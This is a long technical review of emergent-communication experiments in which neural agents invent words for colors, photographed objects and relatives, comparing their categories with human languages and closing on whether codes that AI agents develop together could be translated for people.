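Zhang and colleagues judge the setting with 30 listeners and at least 100 examples per word to be the most human-like overall. It had the highest convexity after play, at 0.37, and a medium-sized vocabulary of 29.7 words. They suggest that moderate extra training supplies enough words while the variety of listeners keeps the categories coherent.

The table doesn't clearly favor this choice. With 30 listeners and at least 200 examples per word, speakers used more words, drifted 10 units less, and had slightly higher success. Their convexity was 0.26, which is 0.06 below the human score, while convexity under the preferred setting was 0.05 above it. If the goal is to resemble human naming, the larger number of examples looks at least as good. If keeping the English meanings matters most, the preferred setting is a poor choice, because its drift is still about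 three times what it was before play.

The human convexity score of 0.32 is a weak target. Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the names people used in individual rounds, where a person might call the same color "green" or "sage" depending on the distractors. A "sage" inside the region for "green" lowers the score for "green", even if both words have compact meanings. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that English color categories are badly scattered. When Carlsson and colleagues scored the World Color Survey's systems by each chip's most common name, the systems were highly convex.

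They also weighted every word equally, regardless of category size, so that a few common words would not dominate the score. If three broad words cover 90% of the colors and score 0.9 each, while seven rare words cover the rest and score 0.2 each, the average weighted by category size is 0.83, but the unweighted average is 0.41. A score near 0.32 could therefore come from overlapping but sensible words, as it probably does for people, or from words that cover unrelated colors. Even a perfect match in convexity would not show that the words match in meaning, since many convex color systems are unlike any human one.

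### What moves the words

Agents' color words did not reliably narrow in meaning when the agents talked about certain colors more often, according to preliminary results from Zhang, Ürker and their coauthors in *AI in Evolang Abstracts*. The researchers had agents play more rounds in a small region of color space, such as the olives. They were trying to produce a change like that in the Old English word *dēor*, which meant any wild animal before it narrowed to "deer", probably because people used it so often when hunting deer. They suggest that color categories may resist narrowing because they overlap and shade into one another, unlike kinds of animals.

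Some of the drift may come from the training method, which gave both agents a bonus for varying their choices during play. The bonus encourages a speaker to try words for colors they don't usually name. When such a use succeeds, the reward makes the speaker more likely to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus could affect the vocabulary and propose varying its size. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the drift comes from the pressure to communicate.

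The agents were also small networks that could say only one word at a time, so they couldn't pick out one of three greens by saying "the grayish green", as a person can. If they could combine words, they might have much less reason to call a green "purple". But semantic drift also occurs in other kinds of agents. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, found that word meanings shifted about twice as much on a forum for AI agents as on human forums.

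Prototype distances don't measure how much an English speaker would misunderstand a drifted speaker. Pairing the drifted speaker with a new listener trained only on the human games would test this more directly. If success fell well below 0.87, the rate before play, the drop would show how much the speaker had come to rely on meanings that its words don't have in English.

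## Agents that name objects in photographs

Color has a standard measure of similarity and naming data from 110 languages, but photographs of everyday objects have neither, and nobody has a complete list of the things one could photograph. Tucker and colleagues nevertheless applied their training method to photographs in 2025 to find out whether agents could communicate about kinds of objects they had never seen, and whether a simple mapping could connect the agents' signals with English words.

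The researchers used ManyNames, a dataset of 25,000 photographs, each with about 36 English names given by people who could answer however they liked. People often disagreed. For example, most called one animal a "bird", but some called it a "duck", which is also correct and more specific. The researchers call the most common name for a photograph its topname, and the dataset has 442 different topnames.

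### Training on a fifth of the names

Tucker and colleagues picked 20% of the topnames (about 88) at random and trained the agents only on photographs with those topnames. They tested the agents on photographs that nobody had called by any of those names. If "bird" was one of them, for example, they excluded any photograph that most people called "duck" but at least one person called "bird". The test objects were therefore quite different from the training objects.

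In each training round, the speaker saw a target photograph and sent a signal, and the listener had to choose between the target and one other photograph. As in the color game, the training objective combined utility, accuracy and complexity. A pretrained vision network called ResNet turned each photograph into 512 numbers, which the agents used in place of the pixels. Another network added noise to imitate imperfect perception.

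The agents never saw the English names, but the names still influenced their training because the two photographs in a round always had different topnames. A speaker could use one signal for everything with the topname "dog" and never lose a round because of it. Ben Zion and colleagues had found that choosing distractors this way brought messages closer to the labels of handwritten digits.

### Communicating about new objects

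The researchers kept the weight on utility at 1 and the weight on complexity at 0.01, and varied the weight on accuracy. They trained five pairs of agents at each setting. Pairs with a higher weight on accuracy generally did better with the new objects.

The benefit seems to come from more informative signals. Agents with different kinds of speaker did about equally well when their signals were equally informative, but some kinds never developed very informative signals. With the complexity penalty, the one-hot agents, whose words have no positions relative to one another, never got above the 50% success rate expected from guessing. The researchers removed the penalty for them.

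With a weight of 0.1 on accuracy, the VQ-VIB speaker had many signals that it used mostly for shirts. With a higher weight, it had signals for more specific things, such as donuts and horses. Its signals for unfamiliar objects were close to those for similar familiar ones. The signal for a sheep, for instance, was close to those for dogs and horses. The researchers compare this to how young children apply words they know to new objects that seem similar.

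Choosing between two photographs is fairly easy, so Tucker and colleagues also tested the agents with 32, where guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. One version of VQ-VIB chose correctly about 60% of the time, more than three times as often as the one-hot agents. Its speaker built each message from four signals, which allows 10,000 possible messages with a codebook of only ten entries. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having more messages available, and the researchers found that a larger stock of messages made communication less human-like.

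In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), agents with different pretrained vision networks learned a common code. To some extent, they could use it to refer to objects that were absent from their training and to tell apart two objects of the same kind, such as two dogs.

### Mapping signals to English words

Tucker and colleagues connected the signals with English using GloVe, a 2014 set of word embeddings based on how people use words in text. They paired the agent's signal for each photograph with the GloVe embedding of one of its English names, then fitted a linear map between the two spaces.

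A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten a space, but it can't move words individually. If the signal for a sheep lies halfway between those for a dog and a horse, its mapped position lies halfway between theirs too. So the map can translate a signal that had no English example, as long as the two spaces have a similar layout.

This also means that the map needs few paired examples in principle. If it can shift the whole space as well as rotate and stretch it, it needs one more suitable pair than its starting space has dimensions. That is 33 pairs for signals with 32 dimensions, as in the color game, and 101 for English embeddings with 100 dimensions. In practice it takes more, because people give the same object different names. With a one-hot code, every signal needs at least one English example, because each signal has its own dimension.

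A good fit to so few pairs would not show that the two spaces have a similar layout, though, because a map with 33 free parameters for each output can fit 33 suitable pairs exactly, even with signals and words matched at random. The similarity has to be tested on words left out of the fitting.

Translating the agents' messages may not always require paired examples. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) describes translating messages about images using a separate collection of English captions, without matching any caption to a message.

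Tucker and colleagues tested their map in a game between a simulated English speaker and a trained agent as the listener. The simulated speaker picked one of the names people had given the target. The map converted that name into the agents' signal space, and the listener chose a photograph. The score was the share of rounds in which it chose the target. (The researchers describe fitting the map from signals to English, although this test needs a conversion from English to signals.)

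They did not score the opposite direction, in which an agent speaks and an English speaker listens. One could test it by giving a person the English word closest to each mapped signal and asking them to pick the photograph. People would need this direction to understand what machines tell one another, and it could fail even if the other direction works. If the agents have separate signals for sitting and standing dogs, an agent given the word "dog" may still pick out a dog, but translating both signals as "dog" for a person loses the posture.

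### Matching the detail of English

The English speaker and the agent listener succeeded more often as the agents' signals became more informative, but their success largely leveled off once the signals were about as informative as the English names. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, had reported the same pattern for complexity, with a threshold at the complexity of English.

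This is likely because the English speaker can't supply the extra detail. A listener that can distinguish a hundred kinds of dog gains nothing from that ability if it only hears "dog". When both players were agents, more informative signals kept helping with new objects.

The researchers also compared the layouts of the two spaces without fitting a map. They calculated how far apart each pair of 100 random photographs was in signal space and in GloVe. They computed the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances, which is 1 if both spaces rank the distances in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. This correlation started near 0, rose until the VQ-VIB signals were about as informative as English names, and then fell.

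A more detailed code can have a lower correlation with English. Take two dogs and a donut. In English, the dogs have the same name, so the distance between them is 0 and both are equally far from the donut. If the agents also use one signal for both dogs, the rankings of the distances match and the correlation is 1. Suppose the agents instead develop a separate signal for each dog, 1 unit apart, with one dog 3 units from the donut and the other 4. This code still groups the dogs together, but the correlation drops to 0.87 because the two distances to the donut are equal in English.

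The experiment used only single labels, so the drop does not mean that the signals cannot be translated. A phrase such as "small white dog" could convey detail that a single noun leaves out.

Tucker and colleagues conclude that limiting complexity brings the agents' communication closer to human language. The photograph experiment supports this only indirectly, because it kept the VQ-VIB agents' complexity penalty fixed and varied the weight on accuracy. When that weight was high, the signals became too detailed. A later experiment varied all three weights.

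### Learning words from shared scenes

People learn and use words in particular situations. In a photograph of a baseball game, "player" might mean the batter or the catcher, depending on who else is in view. But people also have a general idea of what "player" means, which they can use in a new conversation. Gualdoni and colleagues tested whether agents could develop such general meanings if they communicated only in context.

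The researchers also used ManyNames, but took both the target and the distractor from the same photograph. One was the object people had named. The other was the object that looked most like it among those found by an object detector. The pair might be a batter and another baseball player, or a car and a taxi. Both agents saw both objects, but only the speaker knew which was the target. The two objects could have the same English name, unlike the photographs in the 2025 experiment, so the training did not mark the boundaries between names in the same way.

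For the test, the researchers removed the context, so the speaker saw a single object and had to name it, much as the people who supplied the English names had done. The researchers then compared the agents' vocabulary with English by size, complexity and NID.

A code that works in context could easily fail this test. With a batter and a catcher in view, a speaker could use one signal for whichever player is farther to the left, or whichever is brighter. The listener would pick the right player, but the signal would say little about what kind of thing the player is. (This is only an illustration, since the agents received features of the objects and may not have known their positions.)

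*The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that context changes what words need to convey. The agents communicated about sets of artificial objects, such as all blue circles, and were penalized for long messages. Some speakers could see the context in which the listener had to choose and others couldn't. A shared context lets a speaker leave out what the listener can work out. Agents that shared one communicated more successfully and developed more efficient languages, but their words were also more ambiguous.

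Kobrock and colleagues also made speakers, once trained, consider how the listener would probably interpret each message. This made communication more efficient only in languages that had developed with a shared context. The objects in the study were lists of attributes, so the results show how context can shape a vocabulary but not whether it leads to English-like names for objects in photographs.

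### The mix closest to English

Gualdoni and colleagues trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights on utility, accuracy and complexity, always adding up to 1. The speaker could choose from 3,000 signals. The table compares the mix of weights that came closest to English with the three extremes, averaged over three runs. The differences from English can be in either direction.

| Weights on utility, accuracy and complexity | Difference in vocabulary size | Difference in complexity (bits) | NID from English | Success in context |
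|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 559 | 1.76 | 0.84 | 95% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1,687 | 2.80 | 0.60 | 83% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 381 | 5.21 | 0.99 | 58% |
| 0.005, 0.98, 0.015 | 22 | 1.48 | 0.55 | 72% |

Agents trained only for utility played the game best and had a vocabulary quite unlike English. This fits the results of *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), in which successful agents came to represent images in almost the same way as each other without capturing what kinds of objects the images showed.

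Training only for accuracy brought the agents much closer to English but gave them far too many words. Adding a small complexity penalty and a tiny weight on utility nearly eliminated the difference in vocabulary size but improved the NID only from 0.60 to 0.55. The complexity penalty therefore seems to explain the number of words better than it explains their meanings.

Even the complexity did not match especially well. A difference of 1.48 bits is equivalent to having almost three times as many equally common words, or about a third as many. Since the vocabularies were nearly the same size, the agents must have divided the objects among their words differently than English speakers do.

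This difference in detail can't account for the whole NID. The code with a weight of 1 on complexity used a single signal, so its complexity was about 0 and English must have a complexity of about 5.2 bits. If the best agents had split English categories into finer ones, with sharp boundaries and 1.48 more bits of complexity, the NID would have been 1 − 5.2/6.7, or about 0.22. If they had merged English categories instead, it would have been about 0.28. The NID was 0.55, so their categories must often have cut across the English ones.

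The agents matched human naming more closely for typical objects. Gualdoni and colleagues took the 69 topnames that appeared at least 30 times and, for each, selected the 15 photographs on which people agreed most. For these photographs, the NID fell to 0.45. The researchers suggest that the agents had human-like categories for typical members and extra ones for unusual objects, which people also find harder to name. A plot of the agents' signals for women, giraffes and trains supports this, since many of the extra signals were for objects near the edges of those groups.

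Agents with the human-like vocabulary had a 72% success rate in the game, well below the 95% of agents trained only for utility and not far above the 58% of agents whose signals conveyed almost nothing. Gualdoni and colleagues still describe this as high competence, citing evidence that people also fall short of perfect success when they can use only single words.

Gualdoni and colleagues conclude that all three pressures are crucial, but the case for utility is the weakest. Raising success from 72% to 95% would improve the objective, as they write it, by 0.005 × 0.23, or about 0.001. The agents could gain as much by reducing their reconstruction error by half a percent. The extreme settings in the table don't isolate the effect of utility either, because they change all three weights at once.

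But utility may have had a larger influence earlier. The researchers first trained the agents on utility alone for 10,000 epochs and then gradually shifted the weights. The final vocabulary may have kept something from that first stage. Training some agents with the final weights from the start would show whether they need the utility-only stage.

### The influence of human labels

The agents in both photograph experiments learned without English names, but people had trained the agents' vision networks to classify photographs using English labels. A network that has learned to recognize dogs tends to give similar numbers to different photographs of dogs. An agent that groups similar numbers together may then develop a signal for dogs because human categories are already present in its input.

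Gualdoni and colleagues acknowledge this concern but consider the influence negligible. They argue that the classification labels are coarser than the names in ManyNames and, unlike the agents' training, involve no context. They also point out that most of their agents developed vocabularies unlike English even though all had the same kind of vision.

The last argument shows that pretrained vision isn't enough to produce human-like names, but not that agents could develop such names without it. The first argument is also doubtful if the researchers used the standard version of the network. Its training set, ImageNet, has 1,000 categories, including more than 100 breeds of dog, and most people who see a dog don't name its breed.

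Applying a clustering algorithm directly to the visual features would help show how much communication contributes to the match with English. In the 2020 color experiment, such an algorithm came closer to human categories than the communicating networks did. If about 400 clusters of visual features matched English with an NID near 0.55, communication would have added little. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a vision network trained on unlabeled photographs. Gualdoni and colleagues plan to try other visual features.

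The map to English also depends on people because it uses the names they gave to the same photographs. Translation needs some link between the two languages, but this one works best for things that people can see and name. ManyNames covers people, animals, plants, buildings, vehicles, clothing, food and household objects, and nearly everyone has a word for each. If agents developed a signal for a visual pattern that people don't notice, the map would still place it among the English words, perhaps nearest to "shirt" because the pattern often appears on shirts.

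Asking English speakers to find the pattern among several photographs of shirts, using only the translation, could reveal such errors.

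## How much of the likeness comes from human color perception and communicative need

The agents that named objects in photographs used vision networks trained on human labels. The color experiments have a similar problem, because nearly all of them gave the networks information about how people see colors, and some also included information about how people name them.

| Experiment | Input | Where similarity entered | Need distribution | Human words | Likeness to human categories |
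|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction game (2020) | CIELAB | Reward for near misses | Uniform | None | Lower than for a clustering of CIELAB |
| Discrimination game (2021) | CIELAB | Minimum distance between target and distractor | Uniform | None | Partial |
| Training for accuracy and low complexity (2022) | CIELAB with added noise | Error in reconstructing the color | Inferred from human naming | None | Average gNID 0.16 |
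| Random systems | CIELAB | Categories built around prototypes | Prototypes drawn evenly from the chart | None | 62% fairly close to some language |
| Learning and communication over generations | CIELAB | Reward for near misses | Inferred from human naming | None | Closer than the random systems |
| Chains of language models | sRGB | Left to the model | Uniform | Training text | Gemini closer than chains of people |
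| English lessons, then play | Colors from a game people played | Choice of distractors | As in that game | English color words | Large drift from English |
| Photographs (2024) | Features from a vision network | Error in reconstructing the features | As in the photographs | Labels used to train the vision network | NID 0.55 from English |

The researchers measured likeness in different ways, so the last column isn't an exact ranking. But the color systems closest to human ones came from networks trained on an inferred human need distribution or on human text. These experiments also differed from the rest in other respects, such as penalizing complexity or replacing the agents each generation, so the table can't show which difference mattered.

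Every network that invented color words from scratch received colors as CIELAB coordinates. Even sRGB, the format given to the language models, mixes three primary colors chosen to suit human eyes. The World Color Survey's chips come from a chart whose steps in hue and lightness are meant to look equal to people.

### Efficiency depends on whose vision it assumes

The efficiency score also relies on human vision. Chaabouni and colleagues note that the blurred meanings of the Information Bottleneck model played no direct part in their game, and that they added them only afterward to calculate complexity and accuracy. Scoring the networks this way assumes that they treat colors as similar when people do.

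A machine whose sensors differ from human eyes could have a good vocabulary and still get a bad score. In the walking directions example, changing which things counted as similar swapped the scores of two ways of splitting four items. Likewise, if a machine's sensors made shades 1 and 3 look alike and shades 2 and 4 look alike, the split {1,3}/{2,4} would serve it well but have an accuracy of 0 when scored with human similarities.

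To score such a code fairly, researchers would have to find out how similar different colors are to the machine and base the blur on those similarities. A low score under CIELAB would show only that the code doesn't suit human color perception.

This also limits Chaabouni and colleagues' conclusion that efficient color naming doesn't depend on human biology. Their networks developed efficient vocabularies without human memory limits or any reason to save effort when speaking, so neither is necessary. But human color vision is also a biological constraint, and the experiment included it by using CIELAB.

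### The same color vision can lead to different categories

Learners can share human color vision without sharing human color categories. Steels and Belpaeme, in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), simulated populations of ten agents with identical color vision. The agents converted the light reflected by 1,269 color chips into CIELAB coordinates and learned categories with small neural networks.

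In one version, the agents never communicated. Each saw four chips at a time and had to find a category that contained the target chip but none of the other three. In another, the agents also named the target for one another, and successful naming strengthened the category linked to the word. In a third, agents inherited their categories, with random mutations, from the agents that were best at telling chips apart.

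The researchers measured how much the agents' categories differed, with 0 meaning identical. They compared agents within the same population and across five separate populations.

| How agents acquired categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.22 to 9.83 | 10.14 to 11.25 |
| Learning while naming colors for one another | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.83 to 6.08 |
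| Inheritance with mutations | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.67 to 6.26 |

Agents that learned alone became very good at the task but formed different categories, even though they had the same vision, color chips and way of learning. Naming led each population to settle on shared categories, but these still differed between populations. Human-like vision therefore allowed many workable ways to divide the colors.

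The colors in the environment can narrow the choice. Steels and Belpaeme also took 25,000 pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and 25,000 more from photographs of cities. When they ran a clustering algorithm on samples of these pixels, the categories varied about half as much as categories from evenly distributed colors. Natural scenes contain many dull colors and few vivid ones, so different learners find some of the same clusters. The World Color Survey chips don't reflect this imbalance, because each chip is as saturated as its hue and lightness allow.

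### Changing which hues agents can tell apart

Because all these agents had the same vision, the experiment couldn't show how much vision contributed to the similarities between populations. *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues, 2009) tested this by changing the agents' vision and keeping everything else the same. This is the cleanest test of perception in this area, although the agents followed simple rules and were not neural networks.

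The agents saw only hue, represented as a number between 0 and 1. In each round, two agents from a population saw two hues, and the speaker named one of them, the target, for the listener to find. If both hues fell in the same category, the speaker split the category and invented a word for each new part. If the listener chose wrongly, it learned the speaker's word for the target. At first the agents had many categories and competing words. Then words spread to neighboring categories, which merged until the population shared roughly 10 to 20 named categories.

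People can notice smaller differences in hue in some parts of the spectrum than in others. In half of the comparison, the two hues in a round always differed by at least the amount a person would need to tell them apart. In the other half, the minimum difference was the average human threshold, 0.0143, across the whole spectrum. The researchers grouped the populations into simulated surveys, each with 50 separately developed populations of 50 agents, and measured how far the category centers scattered from one population to another.

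The scatter was about 14% larger with flat thresholds than with human ones. Varying the number of agents, the number of hues in a round or the length of the simulation changed the results by at most 10%. Because the thresholds were the only difference, this is good evidence that a shared perceptual bias can make separate populations develop more similar categories, even though no population's categories are fixed in advance.

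Kay and Regier's rotation test on the World Color Survey also gave a ratio of 1.14, a match that Baronchelli and colleagues regard as remarkable. The match should probably count for less than the difference in scatter that the simulation found. The simulation measured scatter along a single line of hues and compared human thresholds with flat ones, whereas Kay and Regier measured it in CIELAB and compared real languages with rotated copies. Such different comparisons could give the same ratio for different reasons.

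The simulation also measured how much the populations resembled one another, not how much they resembled human languages. The scatter would have been 0 if every population had put its categories at the same hues, even if no human language had categories there.

With flat thresholds, agents are equally sensitive at every hue, so no position for a category boundary is favored over another. Any uneven thresholds, human or not, might lead populations to agree on where to put boundaries. As another control, researchers could reverse the human curve, so that agents were most sensitive where people are least sensitive. If these populations agreed with one another as much as populations with human thresholds do, but put their categories elsewhere, that would show that human thresholds affect where the categories fall.

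### Naming random noise

Networks can also lose human-like similarities between objects that are present in their input. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained pairs of agents on photographs of 463 kinds of objects. A vision network trained to recognize such objects turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers. The speaker saw a target and a distractor and sent one of 100 symbols, and the listener had to use it to pick the target.

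After training, the researchers replaced the image features with random numbers. The agents still picked the right one of two noise patterns 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained agents on a version of the task meant to encourage words for kinds of objects, in which the speaker and listener saw different photographs of the same kind of object, such as a beaver. These agents succeeded on 87% of the noise pairs. Because the noise contained no objects, the agents must have been able to use the symbols successfully without recognizing any.

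The agents' internal representations had also moved away from the vision network's. The researchers calculated the similarity of every pair of test photographs in the speaker's representations, in the listener's and in the original input from the vision network. The speaker's and listener's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with those in the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the speaker's representations. The similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

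The four pairs out of 100 that failed to learn the game stayed closer to the input, with a correlation of 0.58 for the speaker. Four pairs are weak evidence, but the result suggests that learning to communicate moved the agents away from the similarities they started with.

When the researchers swapped the target and distractor in a pair of noise patterns, the speaker's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. The symbols seem to have described how the target differed from the distractor, as "the taller one" does, rather than a property of the target alone.

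This result doesn't transfer directly to color. In Chaabouni and colleagues' discrimination game, the speaker received only the target, so it couldn't describe how two chips differed. A color is also represented by three numbers instead of 4,096, so a code has far fewer unfamiliar features to use. These differences may explain much of why color words invented by networks look so recognizable.

Hiding the distractor from the speaker doesn't solve the problem for photographs. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) uses a game in which the speaker sees only the target and the listener must find it among 128 images. The paper points out that agents could win with something like a hash code, a short code calculated from the pixels that could identify every picture without grouping pictures by what they show.

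Most experiments with photographs also use a fixed vision network, so communication can't change what the agents see. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) argues that these experiments can connect a language to the input but not to how the agents perceive it. Its own agents process images in systematically different ways, so it can relate differences in vision to differences in language.

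### How often people need each color

If people talk about some colors more than others, perception alone can't fully explain human color words, because a vocabulary should make finer distinctions among colors that come up often. But nobody has recorded how often speakers of 110 languages have needed to name the color of each chip, so researchers have to assume or infer a need distribution.

The simplest assumption about communicative need is a uniform distribution, in which every color chip is equally likely. Zaslavsky and colleagues instead used the least-informative prior. Roughly, this takes the need distribution under which each language's words would convey the most information about color, then averages these distributions over the languages.

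This method infers communicative needs from the categories it later helps to explain. Suppose a language has two words with sharp boundaries, one covering 10 chips and the other covering 60. The words convey the most information if speakers use them equally often. Each chip in the small category must then come up six times as often as each chip in the large one. Networks trained on such a distribution get more examples of the colors that human languages divide finely. Their training data contains no human words, but it carries some information about the sizes of human categories.

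In 2017, Edward Gibson and colleagues reported that languages convey warm colors such as red and yellow more precisely than cool ones such as blue and green. They also looked for evidence of communicative need outside the vocabulary, and found that the objects people pick out in photographs tend to be warmer in color than the backgrounds. If people mostly talk about objects, they should need warm color words more often. Chaabouni and colleagues took the second need distribution they tested from this work.

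Perception could also explain why people name warm colors more precisely than cool ones. *Do we feel colours?*, a 2025 review of research on color and emotion, notes that people can detect smaller physical differences among warm colors than among cool ones. In 2019, Zaslavsky and colleagues reanalyzed Gibson's findings and concluded that perception could explain the difference in precision. They still found signs that communicative need affects color naming beyond what perception predicted.

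Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) inferred a separate need distribution for each of 130 languages. Speakers needed to refer to some regions of color space 30 times as often as others, and these needs differed among languages, which helped explain why their color vocabularies differ. A single distribution for all languages, like the one Zaslavsky and colleagues used in 2018, can't account for such differences.

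Words for snow provide a test of communicative need with less risk of circularity, because researchers can measure the climate without looking at the vocabulary. *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment* reports that languages with a single word for snow and ice tend to be spoken in warmer places, where people have less need to distinguish them. This supports the idea that need shapes categories, but it doesn't show how strongly need affects color words.

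### Unequal needs for the four shades

Need can favor one set of boundaries over another, as in the example of the four shades on a circle. When speakers need all the shades equally often, {1,2}/{3,4} and {2,3}/{4,1} are equally efficient. Suppose instead that shades 1 and 2 each come up 40% of the time and shades 3 and 4 each come up 10%.

The blur spreads some of the probability to neighboring shades, so before hearing a word, the listener gives shades 1 and 2 a probability of 0.325 each and shades 3 and 4 a probability of 0.175 each. A word lowers the listener's uncertainty from 1.93 bits to 1.81 bits with {1,2}/{3,4} and to 1.72 bits with {2,3}/{4,1}. The reduction is larger with {2,3}/{4,1} because the two common shades have different names.

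| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Inefficiency (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}/{3,4} | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| {2,3}/{4,1} | 1 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The first system is simpler because its speakers say the same word 80% of the time. The second is more complex but closer to the efficiency limit, which breaks the tie. If shades 2 and 3 were the common ones instead, {1,2}/{3,4} would be closer to the limit.

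Even when one pair of shades is four times as common as the other, the two systems' inefficiencies differ by only 0.02 bits. Real languages are 0.18 bits from the efficiency limit on average, so this difference would leave both systems well within the human range. Communicative need can therefore favor some boundaries without making the others inefficient. Need may matter more when small advantages accumulate over many generations, as they could in the experiment that combined learning with communication.

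### Kinship terms and the lack of a perceptual space

Words for relatives show what happens to the efficiency measure without a perceptual space like CIELAB. People may confuse two similar greens, but they rarely confuse their mother with their grandmother. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2026), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, therefore removed this kind of confusion from the model. The speaker has a particular relative in mind, and the listener has to work out which one.

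They measured information loss, the average of −log q(u|w), where q(u|w) is the probability that the listener gives to the right relative u after hearing the word w. They proved that

L = H(U) − C + E[D],

where L is the information loss, H(U) is the uncertainty about the relative before the listener hears the word, and C is the complexity of the speaker's vocabulary. E[D] is the average divergence between what the listener concludes and what an ideal listener would conclude from the same word. It can't be negative, so the best possible loss is H(U) − C.

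As in the color model without its blur, every vocabulary reaches this limit when the listener is ideal, including a vocabulary that uses the same word for mothers and nephews. A low inefficiency score here means that the listener understands how the speaker uses words, whatever the categories are.

Le and colleagues also trained networks to play a naming game with a family tree. The speaker saw the whole tree and sent one word for one of 32 relatives. The listener chose among six candidates, or among all 32 in the final test. When the researchers made the simulated human listener err 1% of the time, the networks' vocabularies ended up closer to the limit than human vocabularies did.

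The networks' naming systems tended to grow more complex as training went on, so the researchers chose the point in training at which the networks' accuracy was closest to that of human communication. They treated the early stop as a stand-in for a limited human lifespan. The similar balance between complexity and information loss depends partly on that choice. The researchers didn't measure whether the networks grouped relatives as any human language does.

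The experiment measured need separately for each language by counting phrases such as "my mother" in large collections of text. In the English counts, mothers came up about 260 times as often as a daughter's daughter, compared with a 30-fold difference for colors. But these counts depend on each language's vocabulary. English uses "brother" for both older and younger brothers, so the researchers divided its count evenly between them, and the data can't show whether English speakers talk more about one than the other. The networks were trained with all relatives equally likely, so the human needs affected their scores and when training stopped, but not how often each relative appeared in training.

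Some human influence remained without the perceptual space, because the family tree gave the networks each family member's gender and relative age, distinctions that human kinship terms often use. A useful follow-up would calculate the NID between the networks' terms and those of the four languages, then repeat the training without these features. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier's older measure of complexity could also help, since it counts the rules needed to define each term. A single word for both mothers and nephews would need more complicated rules than a word for parents.

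### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

Machine categories might resemble human ones even without human perception built in, if different learners tend to represent the world in the same way. There is some evidence that they do. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites work showing that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. Language models also tend to represent equivalent sentences from different languages in similar ways. Vision models trained without language now match ones trained with it, so human labels aren't necessary for learning useful visual representations.

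The models in these comparisons still learn from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, usually of things they care about. Two models may agree because the world has a structure that any good learner would find, or because both learned from data that people produced.

Language models can broadly agree with people and still use different words, since they lose some fine distinctions that people keep. Color may be an especially hard case. Xie and Alanwar note that people born blind learn much about how animals look from language, and that their knowledge matches sighted people's on most points but differs on color. This fits the finding that the similarities language models assign to color descriptions agree much better across languages than with CIELAB.

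The communication experiments give further reasons for doubt. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents had almost identical representations, but they had trained together, and both had moved away from the human-derived input. In the 2020 reconstruction game, separately trained pairs with seven words largely converged on categories that differed from human ones, agreeing with one another about twice as well as they agreed with human languages.

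## What the results imply for translating communication between advanced AI systems

The color experiments suggest a hopeful argument about AI systems that develop their own code while working together. It has three steps:

1. Training on a shared task leads agents to efficient codes.
2. Efficient codes have categories like those of human languages.
3. People can translate a code whose categories are like their own.

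If all of this held, people could expect to understand such a code without having designed it. But the experiments support the link between tasks and efficiency only in simple settings, and they show that an efficient code can have categories unlike any human ones. Shared categories are also neither necessary nor sufficient for translation.

### From tasks to human-like codes

The best evidence that tasks lead to efficient codes comes from the discrimination game with color chips. Networks trained only to tell two colors apart came about as close to the efficiency limit as human languages do. However, they received each color as three CIELAB coordinates, which already place similar colors close together. Agents that Gualdoni and colleagues trained only to pick out objects in photographs had far more features available, and they did this well with a vocabulary that had little in common with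 English.

A task can even favor a code that scores as useless. On the four-shade circle, this happened with {1,3}/{2,4} when agents only had to tell neighboring shades apart. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, survey 181 publications and note that encouraging agents to communicate does not automatically produce a language like ours.

It is clearer that an efficient naming system need not resemble a human one. More than a third of the random color-naming systems that Carlsson and colleagues generated were unlike any surveyed language yet at least as efficient as real ones. Agents' codes came closer to human languages when the agents learned from earlier generations, saw colors in proportions inferred from human naming, or had learned from human text. Agents built from language models would have learned from human text, but agents trained from scratch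 on a job that people never do might have none of these influences.

### Translating by description

The four shades also show why a translator doesn't need matching categories. Suppose English has one word for shades 1 and 2 and another for shades 3 and 4, while two machines have a word for shades 2 and 3. If all the shades are equally common, the machines' word conveys 1 bit of information, because it narrows four possibilities to two.

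Translating this word as the English word for {1,2} loses the whole bit of information. The listener will guess shade 1 or 2, but the target is 2 or 3, so the guess is right a quarter of the time, the same as with no message. The English word for {3,4} gives the same result. The phrase "shade 2 or shade 3" lets the listener guess correctly half the time, which is the best anyone could do with the original word.

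The two sets of categories in this example are maximally different (NID = 1). Translation still works because people and machines can distinguish the same four shades and English can name each of them. If English had only the words for {1,2} and {3,4}, no combination of them would describe {2,3}, because together they cover all four shades and have none in common. So translation needs a shared space of meanings and enough words to describe a region of it.

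The shape of the region a word covers determines how long its description has to be. Suppose a code has seven words for the 330 color chips. If each word covers the chips closest to its prototype, a glossary only has to list the seven prototypes, which takes about 59 bits at 8.4 bits per chip. If the machines assigned words to chips at random, the glossary would have to give the word for every chip, which takes about 926 bits. Compact categories therefore make a code easier to explain, even if their boundaries are nothing like ours. People could probably describe most of the random color systems with phrases such as "between orange and pink".

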